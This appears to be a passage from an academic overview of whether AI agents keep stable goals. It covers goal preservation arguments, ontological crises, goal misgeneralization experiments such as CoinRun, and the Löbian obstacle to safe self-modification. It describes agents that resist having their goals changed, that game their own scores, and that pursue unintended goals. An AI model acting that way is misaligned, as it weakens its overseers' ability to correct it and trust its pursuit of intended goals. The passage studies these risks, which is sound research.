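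An agent is means-rational if it adopts suitable means to its ends, and ends-rational if it chooses its ends for reasons. An ends-rational agent could clearly give up a goal if it found a good enough reason. But people who warn about instrumental convergence usually also accept the orthogonality thesis, so they don't want to assume that a superintelligent AI would choose its ends for reasons. They therefore have to show that goal preservation follows from means-rationality alone.

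According to Southan and colleagues, instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal, because an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the required means to a goal it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her all of Monday and Tuesday. She knows that unless she presses a certain button on Monday, she will have stopped wanting to paint the wall by Tuesday. She paints all day on Monday and doesn't press the button. On Tuesday she no longer wants a blue wall, so she goes for a walk. There seems to be no day on which she had a goal and failed to pursue it properly.

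Their argument implies only that an agent that drops its goal isn't necessarily making a mistake about means and ends. It doesn't imply that agents will drop their goals, and keeping a goal usually does make an agent more likely to achieve it.

The obvious objection is that Marian made her mistake on Monday, when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted a blue wall then, and she knew there wouldn't be one unless she pressed the button. If she had thrown away her brushes on Monday evening, we would say she had failed to take a necessary step towards something she wanted. To get a blue wall, she needed to want to paint on Tuesday just as much as she needed the brushes.

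Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it's normally irrational to deprive yourself of the means you will need to achieve your goal, but they think there is an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian throws away the brushes, on Tuesday she will have a goal she can't achieve, but if she gives up the goal, she won't want anything on Tuesday that is out of reach. The wall will be a failure by the standard of a goal she no longer has.

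This reply seems to replace Marian's goal with a different one. On Monday she wanted a blue wall, not to avoid having unachieved goals on Tuesday, so she had reason to care about anything that would stop the wall from being blue. A person can fail to take the means to an end without ever experiencing the failure, as when someone who wants their children provided for never makes a will.

Still, some goals do work the way Southan and colleagues describe. If you plan to have fish on Friday but expect to be sick of fish by then, you should change the plan, because you only want fish on Friday if you still feel like it. Such a goal is conditional on the desire lasting, so if you lose the desire, the goal no longer applies and you haven't failed at it. The stamp collector's goal may be like this, but Gandhi's plainly isn't, because he wants people to stay alive whether or not he still cares about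 them.

The dispute therefore depends heavily on which kind of agent we mean. If a rational agent is a realistic one, then by the theorem it will keep its goal, apart from harmless changes. Southan and colleagues describe an agent that only has to avoid failing at the goals it has at the time. In the wire example, it avoids failure whether it keeps its goal and makes 100 paperclips or switches and makes 1,000 staples, so it may do either. The ignorant agent was also indifferent, but only because it made a false prediction. This agent can correctly predict that there will be no paperclips if it switches, but it doesn't count that against switching.

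It isn't a hedonistic agent either, since a hedonistic agent positively prefers the staples. But it shares some of the same weakness, because it could avoid all failure by giving up every goal as soon as the goal became difficult. A greenhouse controller like this might look after the plants through an easy spring and abandon that goal in the first heatwave, without breaking any rule it was supposed to follow.

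Southan and colleagues are right that the principle of taking the means to one's ends doesn't settle how an agent should treat ends it won't have later. Anyone who uses the goal-preservation argument must also assume that the agent cares about what happens in the future whether or not it will still care then. This assumption isn't far-fetched. It describes how most people feel about their most important goals, and people who want an AI to finish long, difficult jobs will have reason to build one that cares in this way.

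### A test with random desires

Bostrom's argument is supposed to apply to a wide range of final goals, and Gallow uses decision theory to check whether it does. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. A desire function gives each way the world could turn out a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that satisfy Sia better. We pick this function at random. Every outcome has the same expected number, each outcome's number is as likely to be a given distance above that average as the same distance below it, and learning how much Sia likes one outcome tells us nothing about the rest. Then we ask how likely Sia is to make each choice.

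In a single choice between two options, Sia is always equally likely to prefer either. This holds however we describe the options, even if one involves acquiring more resources or surviving longer.

Keeping its desires is different, because it affects what Sia will choose later. Suppose that Sia can keep or change its desires today, and that tomorrow it will choose between outcomes A and B. If it changes its desires, it will choose B. Suppose also that Sia cares only about which outcome it gets, not about what its desires are, and that it is equally likely to prefer A or B now. If it prefers A, it should keep its desires so that it will choose A tomorrow. If it prefers B, it will choose B whether or not it changes them. Keeping its desires is therefore better in the first case and no worse in the second.

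Gallow finds that Sia is still more likely to keep its desires in this decision if it might also care about the change itself. A simple calculation suggests how large the effect could be. There are now three outcomes, which are A with its old desires, B with its old desires, and B with new ones. If the strength of Sia's desire for each is drawn independently from the same distribution, each has a 1/3 chance of being the one it likes most. Sia should change its desires only if it most likes B with new desires, so it will keep its old ones with probability 2/3. With ten outcomes to choose from tomorrow, the probability would be 10/11, or about 91%, because keeping its desires lets Sia choose its favorite of the ten, while changing them leaves it with its successor's favorite.

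These figures depend on Sia having no other way to control its future self. Gallow also discusses agents that can bind themselves to a plan, as Ulysses did by having his crew tie him to the mast. If Sia could do that, it could commit to choosing A tomorrow and then let its desires change, and in the simple version of the example it would lose nothing. An AI with good enough control over its later behaviour might therefore care less about its later goals than Bostrom's argument suggests.

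Gallow's test gives more support to goal preservation than to most of the other items on Bostrom's list. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, and concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent AI would lead to catastrophe by default. He does find a bias towards keeping desires, but a 2/3 chance is much weaker than a drive that every intelligent agent would have.

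Nobody picks an AI's desires at random. Gallow says it's fair to think that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any other possible desire, but he sets this aside for the sake of argument. The test also can't settle the dispute about Marian, because Sia already evaluates the future by its current desires.

### What the agent has to be like already

The argument works best for an agent whose goal is definite. Bostrom suggests that people often seem happy to let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are, and that some people might want to change some of their final goals because the goals conflict. An AI could be in the same position. If nothing about the controller settles whether a leafy plant that doesn't flower is healthy, an update that classifies such a plant as unhealthy would neither clearly preserve nor clearly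 replace the controller's goal. The controller would have no reason to resist the update, and perhaps no way to tell whether it should.

The goal also has to concern the future. If an agent only wants to make as many paperclips as possible in the next second, and it can make ten whether it keeps or changes its goal, it has no reason to prefer either option. To notice that an action would change its goal, the agent also has to be good enough at predicting and choosing, and agents that optimise imperfectly may not be.

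Above all, the agent has to judge the future by the goal it has now. An agent that does this has a reason to go on doing it. The realistic paperclip machine would refuse to become hedonistic, because its hedonistic successor would soon switch to making staples or give itself the top score for doing nothing. But this can't explain how an agent becomes realistic. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent has an incentive to change its utility function if it tries to maximise its utility at every step, as measured by the function it has at that step. They describe reinforcement learning this way. Whether training produces agents that judge the future by their present goals is an empirical question.

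A powerful AI that was hedonistic or ignorant might drop a bad goal, but it would have no tendency to replace it with a good one, such as switching from growing aphids to growing tomatoes. A hedonistic controller told to grow aphids would switch to whatever goal was easiest to satisfy, and an ignorant one would change its goal only by accident.

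## Does a fixed goal keep its meaning when the agent's beliefs change?

Even if an agent preserves its goal perfectly, the goal can become unclear as the agent's beliefs change. The agent uses its current model of the world to identify the things its goal refers to. A better model may not contain those things, or may divide them in ways nobody had in mind.

The problem arises when the agent's model itself changes, and with it the agent's ontology, the set of things and states the model contains. Ordinary belief updating changes only the probabilities. When the greenhouse controller's moisture probe read "wet", for example, its model already contained dry soil and root rot, along with the number of healthy plants to expect in each case, so the reading changed only how likely each was.

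*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis". De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep some region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its model may not include them at all. It can't work out how good any outcome is until it translates its goal into the new terms.

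### A diamond maker that can't find any diamonds

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes programmers who train a system to produce diamond. They score outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and hard-code a tool that finds carbon atoms in the system's model. Then the system develops nuclear physics, and the basic objects in its model become protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool may now find no carbon atoms in the model.

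The system would be indifferent between all outcomes in the model it believes. Its choices would depend entirely on the small remaining chance that atoms are basic after all. Suppose it gives nuclear physics a probability of 99.9%. Plan A would make 1,000 diamonds if nuclear physics is right and none if it's wrong. Plan B would make one diamond, and only if nuclear physics is wrong. Since the tool counts no diamonds in the nuclear case, the scores are

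A: 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0 = 0

B: 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001

The system chooses plan B and almost certainly makes nothing. Its utility function is exactly the one it started with.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* has a stranger version, in which the agent can only consider universes made of classical atoms. Its simplest explanation for the results of quantum experiments would be an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent sees through its webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. Because it can't believe in a universe made of quarks, it would behave just like an agent that doesn't care what happens in one.

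One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal by what the agent's sensors receive, because the possible inputs stay the same whatever the agent believes about the rest of the world. De Blanc notes that AIXI works this way. But the people who build an agent usually want it to change the world, and its inputs are only a proxy for those changes.

### De Blanc's translation method

De Blanc's solution is to translate each state in the new model into states in the old one, and then use the old utilities. The translation can be uncertain, so each new state gets a set of probabilities over old states:

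new utility of a state = sum of (probability that it corresponds to each old state × utility of that old state)

To find these probabilities, he also uses a second translation, from the old model to the new one. Suppose we start with a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back. If the translations are good, this should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and corresponding states should produce the same sensor readings. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, and a program adjusts the two translations to make the total as small as it can.

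De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five places. The first two columns below show the best translation from ten random starting points. The third column shows the new utilities for de Blanc's goal, and the fourth shows what they would be if the goal had been to stand in the third of the four places.

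| Place in the new corridor | Place in the old corridor | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the goal of standing at the right end, the method gives the answer nearly everyone would expect. The other goal is harder because its utility function fit two descriptions in the old corridor, where the third place from the left was also the second from the right. In the new corridor these are different places. The method sends the agent to the fourth place, which is still second from the right. If whoever set the goal had wanted the agent three places from a door on the left, the agent would be in the wrong place.

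De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions. He suggests that a programmer could specify a family of possible ontologies and have the utility function translated into all of them before turning the agent on. That agent would never face a crisis as long as the family included the true ontology.

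### Dormant infection in the greenhouse

Suppose the greenhouse controller's utility function gives 1 for every plant that is healthy on 1 September and 0 for every sick one. In its model, every plant is either healthy or sick. Then the controller learns about a dormant infection. Infected plants look and grow exactly like the others all summer, but 80% of them collapse in October and the other 20% stay well.

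In spring, the controller has to choose between 100 infected seedlings and 60 uninfected ones. It could count dormant plants by how they look on 1 September or by how they are likely to develop afterwards.

| How a dormant plant counts | 100 infected plants | 60 uninfected plants | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present look (1) | 100 | 60 | Infected |
| By its likely course (0.2) | 20 | 60 | Uninfected |

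The old utility function doesn't determine which way of counting is right. As far as the controller knew, any plant that looked well would stay well with proper care, so the function didn't need to distinguish looking well from staying well. Both ways of counting still give 1 to a thriving, uninfected plant and 0 to a visibly sick one, and so would a function that gave any other value to plants with dormant infections. The controller should choose the infected seedlings if the value for these plants is above 0.6 and the uninfected ones if it's below.

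More information about the infection wouldn't help the controller decide whether to count an infected plant as healthy on 1 September, even if it included the exact day on which each plant would collapse. The utility function doesn't include whether the grower wants a crop in October too. We may be assuming that the grower does if we feel that an infected plant obviously isn't healthy.

De Blanc's method would give dormant plants a value, but that value would depend partly on irrelevant details. Its total includes a separate mismatch for every action the agent can take, but only one in each direction for how things look. If the grower installed a second tap that did exactly what the first one does, predictions about the plants' future would count for more relative to their appearance, which could change the value of a dormant plant.

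Arbital gives similar cases. An agent that wants diamonds and learns about neutrons will discover carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. It then has to decide whether diamonds made from carbon-14 count. Similarly, we may know exactly which parts of a human brain a chimpanzee has and what it can do with them, and still have to decide how much to care about it.

Perhaps a goal doesn't have to cover every case. In *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a discussion of how to extend a concept like "diamond" to new situations, one participant suggests leaving some questions unresolved, such as whether a diamond survives being taken apart molecule by molecule and reassembled. This is sensible when the agent can avoid the doubtful cases, but the controller can't, because it has to plant something. Whether it asks the grower or fills in the goal as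 specificationists describe, it needs something that wasn't in the original function.

### A change of motivation or of representation

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, distinguishes two ways that learning can change what an agent pursues. In motivation drift, the agent's preferences change, as when someone learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, the agent keeps the same preferences but applies them differently because its interpretation of the world has changed. For example, someone who wants to protect pets might decide that cows are pets too.

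The controller rewarded for several seasons underwent motivation drift, because it came to value the weight of tomatoes sold. The dormant infection causes only representation drift, because the controller still prefers a thriving plant to a wilted one, however it classifies plants with the dormant infection.

Representation drift isn't necessarily the milder of the two. Herd and colleagues describe an agent that tries to make people happy. At first it does so in conventional ways and seems benevolent. As it learns more, it still wants people to be happy, but it may decide that the best way to achieve this is to force them to take heroin.

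The usual remedy for motivation drift is to hardwire the goal, so that the agent can't start valuing things for their own sake just because they have led to reward. It has to work out each time what will serve the original goal. But Herd and colleagues argue that this makes representation drift more dangerous, because the agent's behavior then depends entirely on how it interprets one fixed goal.

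People may be protected from this partly because their motivations do drift. Herd and colleagues borrow Pärnpuu's example of a Christian who loses their faith but still thinks helping the poor is worthwhile. Helping the poor may have begun as a way of obeying God, but over the years the person came to value it for its own sake, so it survived the loss of that reason. If it had remained purely instrumental, it should have disappeared along with the belief in God.

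They also report Loosemore's proposal to give an AI a very large number of concepts that it values. Suppose the controller gave equal weight to ten things, such as green leaves, sound roots, flowers and a long life. If it misinterpreted one of them, nine-tenths of its motivation would still push in the right direction. If it valued only health, one misinterpretation could redirect everything it does. The protection is weaker if one discovery affects many of the concepts at once. For example, an infection might affect roots, flowers and lifespan.

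This counts against the idea that the safest goal is a simple one that can't be changed. Rewards and rewrites can't alter such a goal, but the agent has no second value to help it notice when it has misinterpreted the goal.

### The obliqueness thesis

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) uses ontological change to argue that an agent's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, but that different agents can still end up with different values. She rejects both the strong orthogonality thesis, on which intelligence and goals are independent, and what she calls the diagonality thesis, on which sufficiently intelligent agents would all converge on the same values.

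She argues that more intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies, and that the most natural way to write a utility function is in terms of some ontology, so intelligence and utility functions should be correlated. An animal that can't do mathematics won't care about the beauty of a proof. Paperclips seem most relevant to a mind of roughly human intelligence, and a mind far more intelligent than ours may find "paperclip" a very unnatural category. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) made a similar argument earlier, pointing out that some utility functions don't correspond to anything in the physics of our universe.

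Taylor bases her case against full convergence partly on logical induction, a mathematical model of a reasoner that assigns probabilities to statements it hasn't proved. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from a given set of axioms, and such reasoners can settle on different probabilities for them, no matter how long they think. Taylor treats beliefs and values as closely related, so she expects some differences in values to remain after unlimited thinking too. She adds that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible, and that anyone who claims total convergence should justify it.

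She guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, which is almost diagonal, but she admits it's unclear what the number measures. One commenter suspected the angle was 60 degrees. Neither figure is very informative, because nobody has said how to measure the angle.

The same commenter thinks that at least the weak orthogonality thesis survives, meaning that arbitrarily intelligent agents should be able to have any utility function that is coherent and uses an ontology closely matching reality. This seems right, and Taylor's argument mostly concerns agents that begin with a poor ontology and have to abandon it.

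Yudkowsky formulates the thesis as "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals." A defender could say that if a goal is hard to translate into a better ontology, the difficulty lies in the goal, and combining it with intelligence adds no further difficulty. Yudkowsky also imagines aliens offering us a million dollars in new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of them, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake shouldn't either. Taylor basically accepts this, but notes that we would eventually have to decide what counts as a paperclip, and that our answer would depend on both our starting assumptions and our reflection. That is a good reason to expect paperclip maximisers to disagree about staples or very tiny clips, but a much weaker reason to expect them to lose interest in paperclips.

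Wei Dai, another commenter, suggests there might be a general procedure for translating an agent's values from any ontology to any other. Taylor had looked at the problem for a while without finding a satisfactory solution, which Dai considers very weak evidence that none exists. Taylor replies that translation would be easy if new theories only added detail to old ones, but physics hasn't developed this way. If you have a plan of a house, and the house turns out to have more rooms with different connections, you have to warp the old plan to fit the new one. We could choose the translation that requires the least warping, but she doubts there is a uniquely rational way to measure it. Choosing a measure seems to her more like having a preference.

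The second tap in the greenhouse supports her on this point. But it doesn't follow that every translation changes the agent's values. If the controller decides that dormant plants don't count as healthy but judges all other plants as before, it has made its goal more specific. Taylor's argument shows a change of values only when the translation reverses some of the agent's earlier judgments, or when the old goal has no reasonable translation.

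### Goals that point at things in the world

People wanted to drink water before anyone knew that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen, and the discovery didn't change what they wanted. They wanted the stuff in rivers and wells, whatever it turned out to be, rather than whatever fitted their theory of water. If an AI's goal worked like this, it could keep referring to diamonds or healthy plants while the AI improved its descriptions of them.

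Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends something similar for people. When we discover what something consists of, we should by default go on valuing it as before. If we wanted the outside world to be warm for its own sake, and then learned that heat is disordered motion, we should still want it to be warm. This principle is about what we should do, so it doesn't predict that an AI would do the same.

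Goals also keep their meaning more easily because most things people care about exist at a high level of description. A gardener thinks about leaves and roots, which the discovery of quarks did not change. An AI with separate but connected models of plants, cells and atoms could keep a goal about plants even if its model of physics changed completely. Soares thinks that a better understanding of such multi-level models would help keep goals attached to the right things. But these models don't help when the change happens at the level of the goal itself, such as when the controller learns that there are three kinds of plant where it had recognised two.

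Programmers could use examples to build a goal that points to something in the world. Soares suggests that the system could keep its labelled training data and work out again what the labels refer to whenever it finds a better model of the world. One approach discussed on Arbital is to identify diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. After discovering nuclear physics, the system would re-examine what caused the pictures and find objects made of atoms with six protons.

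Commenters on the same page object that this makes the original problem look artificial. A system needs some way of learning what a word refers to, and it can use the same method again after its physics has changed. They trace the problem to the toy example, in which people are inclined to write a model of the world by hand and specify diamonds within it. The objection is largely right about cases like the diamond maker, because a system that learned from examples what diamonds were probably wouldn't forget this when it learned about protons.

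Pointing works less well for the infected plants. Suppose the grower once marked 50 plants as healthy and 50 as sick, and the controller's goal is to have more plants of whatever kind the first 50 were. If none of the 100 plants carried the dormant infection, then "looks well" and "looks well and isn't infected" both fit every mark. If 10 of the plants marked healthy were infected, then "looks well" fits all 100 marks and the other description fits 90. But the grower hadn't heard of the infection, so those 10 marks could easily be mistakes. The controller can examine these fixed examples as closely as it likes, but it still can't learn from them which of their features matters.

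It is also unclear which cause of the grower's marks the goal should refer to. The marks depend on the state of the plants, the light in the greenhouse and the grower's eyesight, among other things. A controller designed to increase whatever makes the grower write "healthy" might do just as well by improving the lighting as by improving the plants.

*Which values are stable under ontology*, another online discussion, includes the argument that changes of ontology never really affect our values. Someone who seems to value faith in God may value the faith itself and never give it up. Or they may value something that goes with it, such as a sense of spiritual purpose, or they may value believing what is true and have thought that God existed. In each case, what they really valued is still there after they change their mind about God. But this assumes that they valued one of these things rather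 than the others. For the controller, a plant's good looks and its good prospects both still exist, but the two had always gone together, and nothing had made the controller value one more than the other.

Another technical obstacle is that a goal has to be linked to the part of the agent's model that represents what the goal is about. AIXI's hypotheses can be any computer programs that predict its inputs, and Arbital notes that there is no general rule for finding the diamonds inside such a program. Limiting the agent to models made of objects and causes might make the search possible. The link could also break long before an AI discovers new physics, because a system that finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds may no longer store them in the part of the model the goal is linked to. Soares calls relearning the labels promising, but says it needs new ideas before anyone can state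 it precisely.

### Whether learning alone makes a goal unstable

Updating beliefs within a fixed model doesn't make a goal unstable. Most changes to the model itself are probably harmless too, at least for a goal about ordinary objects, because learning what things are made of rarely makes it unclear which things they are.

A goal can become ambiguous when an agent learns that features that had always gone together can occur separately. The agent must then choose between those features, and its old utility function can't determine the choice. In the greenhouse, two controllers that began with the same goal and have the same evidence will buy different seedlings if one counts dormant plants by their looks and the other by their prospects. Ten independent two-way choices like this would produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions of the goal, all of which agree with the original on every case it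 covered.

The goal doesn't seem to have changed in such a case, because it never included an answer. But it isn't fixed in the sense that matters to its designers, who can't predict which of the 1,024 versions the agent will adopt. Whether their goal keeps its meaning as the agent learns depends on the rule the agent uses to interpret it.

This somewhat supports the idea that agents in a complex world have to work out what they want as they go. Such an agent will keep finding cases that its goal doesn't settle, and it can find them only by learning. Still, a designer could fix the interpretive rule in advance, for example by telling the controller to treat every doubtful plant as sick. The controller would then have a complete and permanent goal, though it might throw away many plants that the grower wanted to keep.

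## Would a goal be stable if the agent stopped learning?

Learning can make an agent's goal ambiguous, and reward can replace the goal, so the obvious way to keep the goal stable is to stop the agent from learning. A designer could freeze the agent's goal, its beliefs, or both, and the results would be quite different.

A greenhouse controller that has stopped learning can still read its thermometer and turn on the heater when the air is cold, but its beliefs about what tomatoes need and what its equipment does stay fixed. If it lost its readings too, it would be no better than a heater that runs on a schedule, and the temperature would drift from its target within days.

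### Three ways to freeze a controller

If the designer freezes only the goal, the controller keeps learning how to achieve it. This helps if the goal is good, but otherwise it can make things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with two models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. If the scoring is biased, better predictions only make the system more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. For example, a controller that scores plants by how leafy they are can't do much harm while it has learned little about fertiliser. Once it has learned how much nitrogen tomatoes can take, it can fill the greenhouse with leafy plants that have hardly any flowers.

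Suppose the designer freezes only the beliefs. The controller's goal is to keep the plants healthy, and one of its beliefs is that tomatoes do best at 20 degrees, which is true of the variety the grower has always planted. At that temperature, 95 of the 100 plants stay healthy. Then the grower switches to a variety that needs 16 degrees, and every degree above that makes another 10 plants sick. The controller keeps the air at 20, so only 55 plants stay healthy, and the same thing happens the next year. Its goal hasn't changed, but far fewer plants stay healthy because its belief about temperature is out of date.

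Freezing the controller's beliefs doesn't protect its goal, either. To solve the problem, the owner might reward the controller whenever it lets the air cool to 16 degrees. The reward can't correct the belief that this temperature makes tomatoes sick, so it can only change what the controller wants. The controller might come to want cool air for its own sake, in which case it will do well until the grower goes back to the old variety. Or it might come to want sick plants, since it believes cool air produces them, and then it may also stop watering the plants.

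If the designer freezes both, nothing the controller experiences can change its goal. This is harder than it sounds, because a language model can drift from its assigned goal during a long task even though its weights stay the same. But it may be unclear what the goal is. A controller whose final goal is healthy plants, and which can't revise its belief that they need 20 degrees, will keep the air at 20 while the new variety sickens. A controller whose final goal is to keep the air at 20 degrees will do the same. Nobody had any reason to care which kind of controller it was while the grower planted the old variety.

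### The agent that ran past the coin

Experiments in the early 2020s found this ambiguity in trained AI systems. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, but during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. After training, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles well. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal.

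Another agent had learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, although its training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered. A third agent earned reward only for opening chests and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chest, though it needed only half.

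Freezing the CoinRun agent would preserve its behaviour, but the agent may not have had a single goal to preserve, even before anyone moved the coin. "Go right" seems to fit, because when the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the system also had a component that estimated how good each situation was, and training used those estimates to teach the component that chose the actions. The estimates were highest just before the wall and about the same with or without a coin. One part of the system had apparently learned to go right, and another to rate being at the wall highly. The coin also had some effect, since the agent reached it more often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

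Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) avoid this difficulty in *Goal Misgeneralization* by defining goals through behaviour. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does well at the corresponding task, and it can be consistent with several goals at once. One agent they tested had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and had learned to follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a guide that always took a wrong order. The agent could observe that it was losing points, but it kept following the guide and scored worse than if it had stood still.

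In another of their experiments, the agent never stopped learning. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. As it got better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when few were left, and its reward recovered. When the researchers changed the rules so that no trees grew back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down, and by then it was too late to learn to leave some standing.

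Shah and colleagues see this as a case of goal misgeneralization, in which the agent at first pursued chopping trees quickly instead of sustainably. We could also say that it always wanted as much reward as possible and hadn't learned how trees grow. Either way, it recovered because it was still getting feedback and the damage was reversible.

Designers can also reduce the problem before they freeze an agent. Langosco and colleagues got much better results when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why such exceptions need to be common enough. Suppose every situation gives a score from 0 to 1, and a substitute goal conflicts with the intended one in a share α of the training situations. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most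 α on average, so if α is no larger than ε, training that can stop within ε of the best average score may produce that agent. For instance, if only 1% of the controller's training involves varieties that do badly at 20 degrees, and training stops within 2% of the best score, it may produce a controller whose goal is just to keep the temperature at 20 degrees.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest looking for the training situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the agent comes within ε of the best result in those situations, it will come at least that close in every situation the designers can generate. In their experiments, methods based on this idea reduced goal misgeneralization but didn't eliminate it. The approach also requires that designers can produce these situations and reward the right behaviour in them. It wouldn't help a grower who doesn't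 know that some tomatoes need 16 degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists goal misgeneralization as one way AI models can become misaligned, and uses the coin as its example.

### Small errors in self-modification

An agent that can rewrite its own code stays fixed only if it chooses to. In the model by Everitt and colleagues, a realistic agent that always chooses perfectly will make only harmless changes to itself. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model to study agents whose choices are slightly imperfect.

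The agent again discounts the future by a factor γ for each step. An imperfect optimiser may choose an option whose expected total is up to ε below the best. This sounds harmless, but the agent gives later losses very little weight. A loss of δ from step t onwards counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, so the agent may accept it as long as that product is no more than ε. The loss at step t can therefore be as large as

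ε / γ^(t−1)

until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), which is all the value there is.

Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs. These agents' possible losses don't grow. The table shows the largest possible losses, out of a total value of 10, for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

| Step | Imperfect choices | Slightly wrong utilities | Slightly wrong beliefs |
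|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 67 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.65 |

The three kinds of error can't be compared directly, because 0.01 is an amount of total value in one case, utility per step in another, and probability in the third. But only imperfect choices allow the loss to grow exponentially. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs still chooses the successor it believes is best, so it has no reason to build one that it expects to do worse.

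A simpler calculation shows the difference between repeating a mistake and making new ones. Suppose each version of the greenhouse controller builds a next version that keeps 1% fewer plants healthy. If the first version keeps 95 plants healthy, the version 100 steps later keeps about 35, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If every version had instead copied a single mistake that reduced the number of healthy plants by 1%, about 94 would still be healthy.

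In the model, however, the possible loss grows only because the agent discounts the future. With γ = 0.999, the possible loss at step 45 would be barely above 0.01. Designers may still choose a lower γ because planning far ahead takes too much computation.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim every imperfect agent would do this badly. They assume the agent can change itself in any way at any time, and that nobody can correct it. Freezing its beliefs wouldn't prevent the decay, which comes from how the agent chooses. Feedback might prevent it, if people could notice the decay and intervene.

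### Proving that a successor is safe

An agent could try to avoid such errors by changing itself only when it has a proof that the change is safe. Suppose the controller never acts without a proof that the action won't harm the plants, and it wants to install a faster version of itself that follows the same rule. It can't check all the new version's proofs beforehand, because the new version is meant to find proofs that the controller hasn't found. So it has to assume in general that whatever the new version proves safe really is safe. If both versions use the same rules of proof, the controller has to trust everything its own rules can prove.

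Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes this impossible. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains, the theorem applies to any proof system at least as powerful as standard arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X.

Let X be "flooding the greenhouse is safe". If the controller could prove that X is true if it can be proved, then it could prove X, and it would be free to flood the greenhouse. The same goes for every other statement, including that flooding the greenhouse is not safe. A controller that could prove the general principle that everything it can prove is true could therefore prove anything. If its rules are consistent, it can't prove the principle, even if the principle is true.

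The controller may be able to prove that a successor with weaker rules reasons soundly, but then each generation could prove less than the last. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes this problem, the Löbian obstacle, for a chain of agents that each have to prove that building the next one will achieve their goal. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), an agent considering changes to its own code can't even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. The problem becomes easier if the successor is allowed to think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean limiting which parts of its code it can rewrite.

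The obstacle affects more than machines that search for proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way. It offers two new logics that avoid the problem.

Most AI systems don't prove anything before they act. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to reasoning with probabilities. They sketch proofs that certain agents that maximise expected utility would never strictly prefer to modify themselves. But their most realistic result needs strong assumptions. For example, each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be before it knows what it will choose, which they compare to knowing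 how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

They also point out that an agent can't use feedback to fully test a permanent change to itself. If the controller tries a new watering schedule for a week, it can look at the results and go back to the old one. But if it changes itself permanently, the consequences never end, so it will never have observed them all. An agent that insisted on certainty would have to reject most changes to itself, which would make its goal very safe but also make it miss many improvements.

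### Goals about changing goals

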